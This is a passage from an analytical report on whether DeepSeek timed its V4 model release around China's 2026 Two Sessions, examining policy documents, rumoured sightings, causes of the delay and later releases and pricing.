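Other figures allow a rough estimate of that part. China's two main grid companies plan to invest nearly 5 trillion yuan between 2026 and 2030, or about 1 trillion a year, according to Yicai Global's *China’s Power Grid Investment Hits USD24.5 Billion in First Quarter*. Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026) reports an official forecast of 4 trillion yuan for computing networks over the same period, an average of 800 billion a year, mostly from companies. If 2026 is a typical year, grids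 and computing together will receive about 1.8 trillion yuan, or roughly a quarter of the 7 trillion, with computing alone making up about 11 percent of the 7 trillion.

Digital Today probably also counted some money twice. Underground pipes, for example, are both one of the six networks and one of the uses of the special bonds.

Public spending on science and technology for 2026 is also nearly 1.3 trillion yuan, but this is separate from the bonds. It is 7.1 percent higher than in 2025 and includes 426.4 billion yuan from the central government's own budget, a rise of 10 percent. The money covers every field of science. The Ministry of Finance mentions support for integrated circuits and for AI in robots but gives no amount for either.

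| Amount in yuan | What it is | Share for AI |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 trillion | Ultra-long special bonds for 2026 | Not stated; at least 450 billion is for trade-ins and equipment |
| Over 7 trillion | Expected public and private investment in 2026 | Perhaps 11 percent for computing of all kinds |
| Nearly 1.3 trillion | Public spending on science and technology in 2026 | Not stated |
| 4 trillion | Expected investment in computing networks, 2026 to 2030 | Not stated, but probably large |

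### How officials prepared the texts

Party leaders settled the direction of the five-year plan more than four months before the NPC voted on it. The Central Committee adopted their proposals at a meeting that ended on 23 October 2025, according to the communiqué reprinted in Hangzhou Normal University's *高教动态* (2025), a newsletter on higher education. The same issue, dated 31 October, has an item on universities already preparing their own five-year plans. A week later, Caixin Global's *Tech Self-Reliance, AI Take Spotlight in China's Five-Year Plan* (2025) reported that technological self-reliance and the use of AI in industry were among the priorities.

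The NDRC then wrote the full draft with other government bodies, according to a report during the meetings by the Xinmin Evening News (2026), a Shanghai newspaper. The Chinese government's *中华人民共和国国民经济和社会发展第十五个五年（2026—2030 年）规划纲要* (2026), the draft that went to the NPC, is based on the Party's recommendations, according to its first sentence. By the time it went to the NPC, officials had worked out the 20 indicators and the 109 projects, 28 of them for new industries and technologies.

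The Government Work Report has a shorter cycle, from the Party's economic conference in December through the premier's consultations in January to his speech in March. The government had already begun some of the year's spending before the NPC approved the budget, as Chinese law allows. The Ministry of Finance reports that the central government spent nearly 2 trillion yuan in January 2026, about 13 percent of its total for the year.

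After the meetings, China Information News (2026) printed a Xinhua commentary that described the vote on the plan as turning the Party's position into the will of the state. The vote therefore gave the plan legal authority, but it came at the end of the process.

If V4 had come out on 2 or 3 March, Li could perhaps have added a sentence to his speech, but nobody would have revised the 2030 targets because of a new model. DeepSeek could have influenced the texts only by showing V4 to officials privately months earlier, and then the public release date would not have affected them.

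A launch could still have affected the talk around the documents, in ministers' press conferences and delegates' interviews.

### Which companies and products officials mentioned

Li's passages on AI and the NDRC's section on AI Plus praise Chinese AI collectively and name no company. Li credited "China-made large AI models" with leading the development of the world's open-source AI in 2025, and the NDRC claimed that China led the world in open-source models. DeepSeek could take a good share of the credit even without V4, since R1 and its later revisions were among the best-known of these models.

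The two reports do name other products. Li mentioned the aircraft carrier Fujian and the space probe Tianwen-2. The NDRC mentioned the C919 airliner and Zuchongzhi 3.0, a prototype quantum computer. All four came from state-owned companies or public institutions, so a private company's chatbot would have been an unusual addition. But the NDRC also mentioned Jiangsu's city football league, so a name did not have to be strategically important to be included.

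Xinhua's account of the 6 March press conference does not mention any AI company either. It mentions Wu Qing, the securities regulator who had joked about DeepSeek a year earlier, only for his remarks about making the markets more transparent and predictable.

The main documents did not single out DeepSeek, although at least one of the about 5,000 delegates in Beijing almost certainly mentioned it in an interview or a proposal. Digital Today linked the investment in computing to DeepSeek, but that was its own explanation and not a quote from an official.

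### How well V4 would have fitted

V4, a cheap open model that ran well on Huawei's Ascend chips, would have suited the official themes. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution in Washington, told Digital Today that the policy came from frustration and an urgent wish to end China's dependence on American chips and other core technologies. A famous model running on Ascend would have let officials claim some progress.

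But the government already had other examples. GLM-5 and Qwen 3.5 were recent open models, and Doubao 2.0 was built for agents. Spark X2, which iFlytek had trained entirely on Chinese hardware, was arguably a better example of self-reliance in chips than V4. All four had come out by 16 February. If the government had badly wanted a new model to show off at the meetings, it could have promoted any of them, but the main reports mention none.

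The policies also gave DeepSeek a reason to stay on good terms with officials. Li promised faster stock-market listings for companies that develop core technologies and more venture capital for start-ups, and DeepSeek was about to seek outside money for the first time. Working with Huawei was one way to gain goodwill, and timing V4's release to coincide with the Two Sessions might have helped a little too.

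These are motives, not evidence that anyone at DeepSeek or in the government acted on them when choosing a date. The new plan runs until 2030, so V4 fitted the policy just as well when it came out in April.

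## The missed date and the releases of April to August 2026

DeepSeek released no model on Monday 2 or Tuesday 3 March, the two working days left in the Financial Times's forecast for V4, or during the Two Sessions. It had never confirmed a date, and it gave no explanation. Twice during the meetings, however, people thought V4 had appeared.

### The sightings in March

TechBriefly (2026) reported that a "V4 Lite" had appeared on DeepSeek's website on Monday 9 March, but the article does not say who saw it or what it could do. DeepSeek never released a model under that name, though V4-Flash, the smaller of the two April models, would fit the description. The sighting may have been a test page for an early Flash, or a mistake.

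The other sighting was definitely mistaken. On 11 March an unnamed developer put a free model called Hunter Alpha on OpenRouter, where Zhipu had anonymously tested GLM-5 a month before. According to a Reuters report on TechCentral, the model's profile page listed a trillion parameters and a context window of up to a million tokens. Chinese media expected similar specifications for V4, so developers suspected that Hunter Alpha was V4 and that DeepSeek was quietly testing it. TechBriefly suggested that a second anonymous model, Healer Alpha, might also be an early version of V4.

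A week later, on 18 March, the phone and car maker Xiaomi revealed that Hunter Alpha was its own and described it as an early test build of MiMo-V2-Pro, a model meant to run AI agents. The connection to DeepSeek was Luo Fuli, the leader of Xiaomi's model team, who used to work at DeepSeek and helped to build R1.

The match between Hunter Alpha and V4 was never good evidence, because it was based on comparing an anonymous model with rumours about an unreleased one. V4-Pro turned out to be considerably larger than Hunter Alpha.

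Hunter Alpha appeared on the day the CPPCC closed, one day before the NPC closed. If it had been V4, commentators could have said that DeepSeek had released it in time for the Two Sessions. But the model was Xiaomi's, and Reuters gave an ordinary commercial reason for the anonymous test, saying that developers use such tests to get unbiased feedback. Luo called the release a "quiet ambush", but "not because we planned it".

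### From the April forecasts to the preview

The forecasts narrowed as April went on. TechBriefly had predicted an April launch, citing Whale Lab. On Friday 3 April, The Information said that V4 would probably come out within the next few weeks, according to Reuters' *China's DeepSeek V4 model will run on Huawei chips* (2026). It added that DeepSeek was working on two more V4 variants for Chinese chips, each aimed at different abilities.

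On 8 April DeepSeek added a choice of two modes to its website, a quick mode for everyday conversation and an expert mode. CnTechPost's *DeepSeek feature update sparks anticipation for V4 model* (2026) reported speculation that the expert mode was already using V4. The change was a better clue than Hunter Alpha, because DeepSeek told people to try V4 through the same two modes when it came out. DeepSeek had therefore been preparing the site at least sixteen days before the launch, whether or not V4 was already running there. The nearest equivalent before the March date was the chatbot's longer context window in February.

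Two days after the change to the website, the Chinese outlet Chuangzhiji reported that Liang had told his staff to expect V4 in late April, according to CnTechPost. Chuangzhiji also said that V4 would be on the scale of a trillion parameters, have a context window of about a million tokens and work closely with Huawei's Ascend chips. The report was right on all these points. The Financial Times's sources, speaking only days before the supposed launch, had been wrong about both the date and the kind of model.

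*China's DeepSeek Unveils New AI Model Just Hours After OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Release* (Liu, 2026) reports that DeepSeek announced the V4 preview around noon Beijing time on Friday 24 April. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and uses 49 billion of them for each token, while V4-Flash has 284 billion and uses 13 billion. Both can take in a million tokens at once. Huawei announced support for the models the same day. DeepSeek conceded that V4 was still about three to six months behind the best models.

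Nvidia's shares rose by more than 4 percent that day, whereas they had fallen 17 percent in a single session because of R1, as the writer Weijin noted in the essay *DeepSeek V4*. BNN Bloomberg's *DeepSeek previews new AI model adapted to run on Huawei chips*, a Reuters story, reported that the Chinese labs Zhipu and MiniMax each fell 9 percent, while the Chinese chipmakers SMIC rose 10 percent and Hua Hong 15 percent. Investors apparently saw V4 as a threat to other Chinese labs and good news for Chinese chips.

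### Why V4 was late

V4 came out sixteen months after V3 and more than seven weeks after the date the Financial Times had reported. The reasons for the sixteen-month gap may not explain the delay from March to April.

Four explanations are in circulation, and they lead to different expectations:

| Explanation | What it predicts |
|---|---|
| DeepSeek had to adapt V4 to Huawei's chips | A launch once V4 runs well on Ascend, with Huawei ready on the day |
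| DeepSeek was short of computing power | Limited service at launch, missing features and prices that discourage heavy use |
| The model was not finished | Large improvements soon after launch, without a new design |
| DeepSeek refuses to release models early | No launch until the model meets its own standard, whatever the date |

The Huawei explanation has the most reporting behind it, but much of it is about the long wait rather than the missed date. The Decoder's *Deepseek reportedly delayed its latest AI model after technical issues* relays a Financial Times report from August 2025 that Chinese regulators had encouraged DeepSeek to move from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's Ascend chips after R1 came out. DeepSeek then tried to train R2, the planned successor to R1, on Ascend, but could not complete a successful run even with Huawei's engineers on site.

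Zhou Xinyu of the Chinese technology site 36Kr gives a similar account, which ChinaTalk translated in *DeepSeek V4*. She attributes V4's delay to moving the training software from Nvidia to Ascend and to changes in how DeepSeek made decisions. Her sources described a serious training failure in mid-2025, when staff disagreed about the direction of training and Liang made demands that were hard to reconcile with the work. This may well be the same failure as R2's. ChinaTalk thinks the pressure to prove Chinese chips probably delayed V4 by months.

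But that failure happened at least half a year before the Financial Times's sources spoke of an early March launch. They presumably knew about it, so it can't be why their date was wrong.

The better evidence on the delay itself is The Information's April report that DeepSeek had spent months rewriting code with Huawei and Cambricon. The Information also wrote that Huawei would start mass production of the Ascend 950PR that month. Huawei's announcement on launch day would be expected if DeepSeek had waited for this work. However, the Financial Times's sources had said in February that DeepSeek had already optimised V4 for the Chinese chips. Either they were too optimistic about that as well, or something else delayed V4 in March.

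Whether the move to Ascend explains the delay also depends on how much of V4 DeepSeek trained on those chips. Huawei said its chips had a part in V4's training, a stronger claim than its promise that they would run the finished model. Quartz (2026) pointed out that the size of that part is unknown, and ChinaTalk concluded that V4 was still an Nvidia-trained model. If DeepSeek did little of the training on Ascend, it could still have lost a lot of time to failed attempts, but the move would be a poor explanation for a delay in the last few weeks, when the remaining work was mostly on running the model.

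#### Whether Beijing asked for the Huawei work

Chris McGuire, one of three fellows who assessed the model in the Council on Foreign Relations' *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry* (2026), wrote that DeepSeek had optimised V4 for Ascend "reportedly at Beijing's direction". He does not name the report. In the Financial Times's milder 2025 account, regulators encouraged DeepSeek, and Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025) uses the same word. A Chinese company may find such encouragement hard to refuse, but it is weaker than an order.

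If official pressure did slow V4 down, the state made the model too late for the Two Sessions, even if no official had the date in mind. In that case, anyone in government who wanted V4 out in March would have been working against the government's own chip policy.

#### Computing power

DeepSeek itself reported the shortage, warning at launch that it could serve V4-Pro only at limited capacity. In late March, its service had gone down for nearly twelve hours, its longest outage so far. CnTechPost treats the outage as a sign of scarce computing power, although outages can have other causes.

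According to 36Kr, DeepSeek postponed its work on the missing features, image and video generation, mainly because it lacked computing power and cash. If the Financial Times's sources had heard of a plan that DeepSeek later cut back, that would explain why they described a multimodal model.

A shortage of chips for serving customers is a less plausible explanation for the missed date than a shortage of chips for training. DeepSeek was still short of chips for serving customers when it launched in April, so it could have launched in March too. A shortage of training chips would have delayed the model's development.

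#### An unfinished model

The best evidence that V4 was unfinished came after the launch. The official V4-Flash, released on 31 July, has the same architecture as the April preview, and Caixin reports that DeepSeek credited all of the improvement to post-training, the later stage in which developers teach a trained model to follow instructions and carry out tasks. Reuters' *DeepSeek Releases Official V4 Pro Model as it Steps Up Expansion* (2026) reports that the official Flash beat the April preview of Pro, a model more than five times its size, in several independent tests.

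So DeepSeek still had a lot of post-training to do in April, and presumably even more in early March. That makes an ordinary delay plausible, though it doesn't prove that V4 was unfit to launch in March, since labs keep improving even good models after release. DeepSeek had also been losing core staff. ChinaTalk cites a list by the Shanghai news site The Paper of those who had left for companies including Tencent, ByteDance and Xiaomi.

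#### A refusal to ship early

A strict refusal to release unfinished work doesn't explain the delay, because DeepSeek put out a preview that it could serve only in limited amounts and that a much smaller model overtook in three months. Some sources still present the delay as a matter of principle. According to Bloomberg's summary, the CCTV-affiliated account Yuyuantantian said that DeepSeek had put deep work on Ascend ahead of rapid iteration. DeepSeek also professed a commitment to "longtermism" in its April notice.

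A looser version is more believable: DeepSeek has a minimum standard and lets a date pass if the model does not meet it. It did so in July with a date it had announced itself, so it is unlikely to have rushed V4 out for a political meeting it had never mentioned.

Work on Huawei's chips probably accounts for a good part of the sixteen months. Either an unfinished model or unfinished chip software could plausibly explain the seven weeks after 2 March, and outsiders would have had trouble telling which. Wei Sun of Counterpoint Research linked the two in April, telling AFP that re-engineering for Chinese chips could slow development and also hurt a model's performance.

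### The new date as a deliberate choice

V4 had missed the Two Sessions, but commentators soon saw significance in its 24 April release date too. The Next Web's *DeepSeek returns with V4-Pro and V4-Flash, a year after its ‘Sputnik moment’* called the timing "deliberate" because it came "approximately one year after" R1, but cited no source for this.

The dates fit poorly with the idea that DeepSeek timed the V4 preview to mark the anniversary of R1. R1 came out on 20 January 2025, fifteen months before the preview, so DeepSeek missed the first anniversary by 94 days. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Unveils Flagship AI Model a Year After Breakthrough* (2026) also rounded the gap to a year, but only to remind readers of R1.

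Two other events were much closer to V4's release. OpenAI had released GPT-5.5 hours earlier, which Liu took as a sign of how fast the global race was moving. The previous day, the White House had accused Chinese entities of copying the abilities of American AI models on an industrial scale. Jessica Brandt, another Council on Foreign Relations fellow, mentioned the one-day gap while arguing that V4 owed something to such copying, but she did not say that DeepSeek had chosen the date in response.

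Doing so would have been difficult. DeepSeek published the model files and a long technical report, and Huawei had its own announcement ready. The companies could not have prepared all of that overnight, though DeepSeek could have had everything ready and chosen when to release it. The report of Liang's late-April target had also been public for two weeks by then, so neither GPT-5.5 nor the accusation can have prompted that target unless DeepSeek knew of them well in advance.

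The influence could have run the other way. Officials in Washington and managers at OpenAI could read the Chinese press, and either might have wanted to act first. There is no evidence of this, but the dates alone fit this explanation equally well.

Coincidences of this kind are common. If ten events that a journalist might connect with a new Chinese model are scattered at random over a thirty-day month, the chance that at least one falls within a day of the launch is about 65 percent, and the chance that two or more do is about 26 percent. Ten is a guess, but not a high one for a month that also had Huawei's chip rollout, DeepSeek's first search for outside investors and preparations for Donald Trump's May visit to Beijing.

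The holiday calendar is another, more mundane possible explanation for the timing. The preview came out seven days before the Labour Day holiday on 1 May, and R1 and some other DeepSeek releases also came shortly before Chinese holidays. That pattern was suggestive at best, and one more case does not strengthen it much.

### GPT-5.4 and the Two Sessions

The American company OpenAI released an important model, GPT-5.4, on Thursday 5 March, the day the NPC opened, though it may already have been Friday in Beijing. It had released GPT-5.3 Instant two days earlier, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.4 sets new records on professional benchmarks* (2026). That was 3 March, just before the Two Sessions began and the last day on which V4 could have met the Financial Times's forecast.

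Commentators explained the release of GPT-5.4 in terms of OpenAI's business. Fortune (2026) saw it as part of a race with Anthropic for corporate customers, and described new connections to financial data services such as FactSet and Moody's. Willison (2026), in *Introducing GPT‑5.4*, found it interesting that OpenAI stressed spreadsheets, presentations and documents, given Anthropic's recent focus on business uses. The Next Web also brought in American politics, reporting that the model arrived while users were cancelling their subscriptions over OpenAI's deal with the US Department of Defense.

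OpenAI released GPT-5.4 on the day China's premier promised progress in AI. Someone could argue, and perhaps someone did, that OpenAI chose the date to show the delegates in Beijing and the rest of the world who was ahead. American commentators had made much the same argument about DeepSeek's R1 and Trump's inauguration.

It is reasonable to think a political motive more likely in DeepSeek's case than in OpenAI's, because DeepSeek is Chinese and has to maintain a relationship with the Chinese government, while OpenAI does not offer its services in mainland China and gains nothing from the delegates' attention. But that suspicion comes from what people already believe about DeepSeek, and the date adds very little to it. The launch of GPT-5.4 also coincided with the NPC's opening, and OpenAI almost certainly did not have the NPC in mind.

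### The general release

DeepSeek gave no date for the finished version when it released the preview. On 29 June it promised the official V4 for mid-July, with better performance in agent tasks, mathematics and coding. It may have chosen that date because it had said in April that it would switch off the old names developers used to call its models on 24 July. A mid-July release would have given developers the finished V4 shortly before they had to change over.

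Flash arrived on 31 July, about two weeks late, in an update to the developer documentation. Pro followed about two weeks later. China Daily's *China's DeepSeek upgrades its V4 Pro model* (2026) says that DeepSeek released it late on Wednesday 12 August. Willison (2026), in *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)*, also found it available that day, with no obvious announcement. DeepSeek's notice is dated 13 August, and the model's name, V4-Pro-0813, uses the same date. Developers could apparently use the model a few hours before DeepSeek announced it.

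The finished Pro improved mainly on agent tasks. Users could also choose how much effort the model put into a task, with a low setting for simple jobs and a maximum setting for complex ones. Reuters described the release as an attempt to regain ground from Chinese rivals.

The new prices that DeepSeek had announced in June took effect at the same time. Using the models at peak times, which TechNode gives as 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. every day, would cost twice as much as at other times. This encourages customers to move work that can wait to the evening or night, which helps a company that doesn't have enough chips for the busiest hours. DeepSeek also raised its prices for both models, although in April it had expected new Huawei chips to make Pro cheaper later in the year. Either the chips were arriving more slowly than DeepSeek had hoped, or customers were using all the added capacity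 as soon as it became available, though DeepSeek had also just taken on outside investors and may have wanted more revenue.

DeepSeek followed V4-Pro with the experimental vision model on 21 August, V4.1-Flash on 10 September, an update to that model on 17 October and a set of tools for building chatbots on 13 November.
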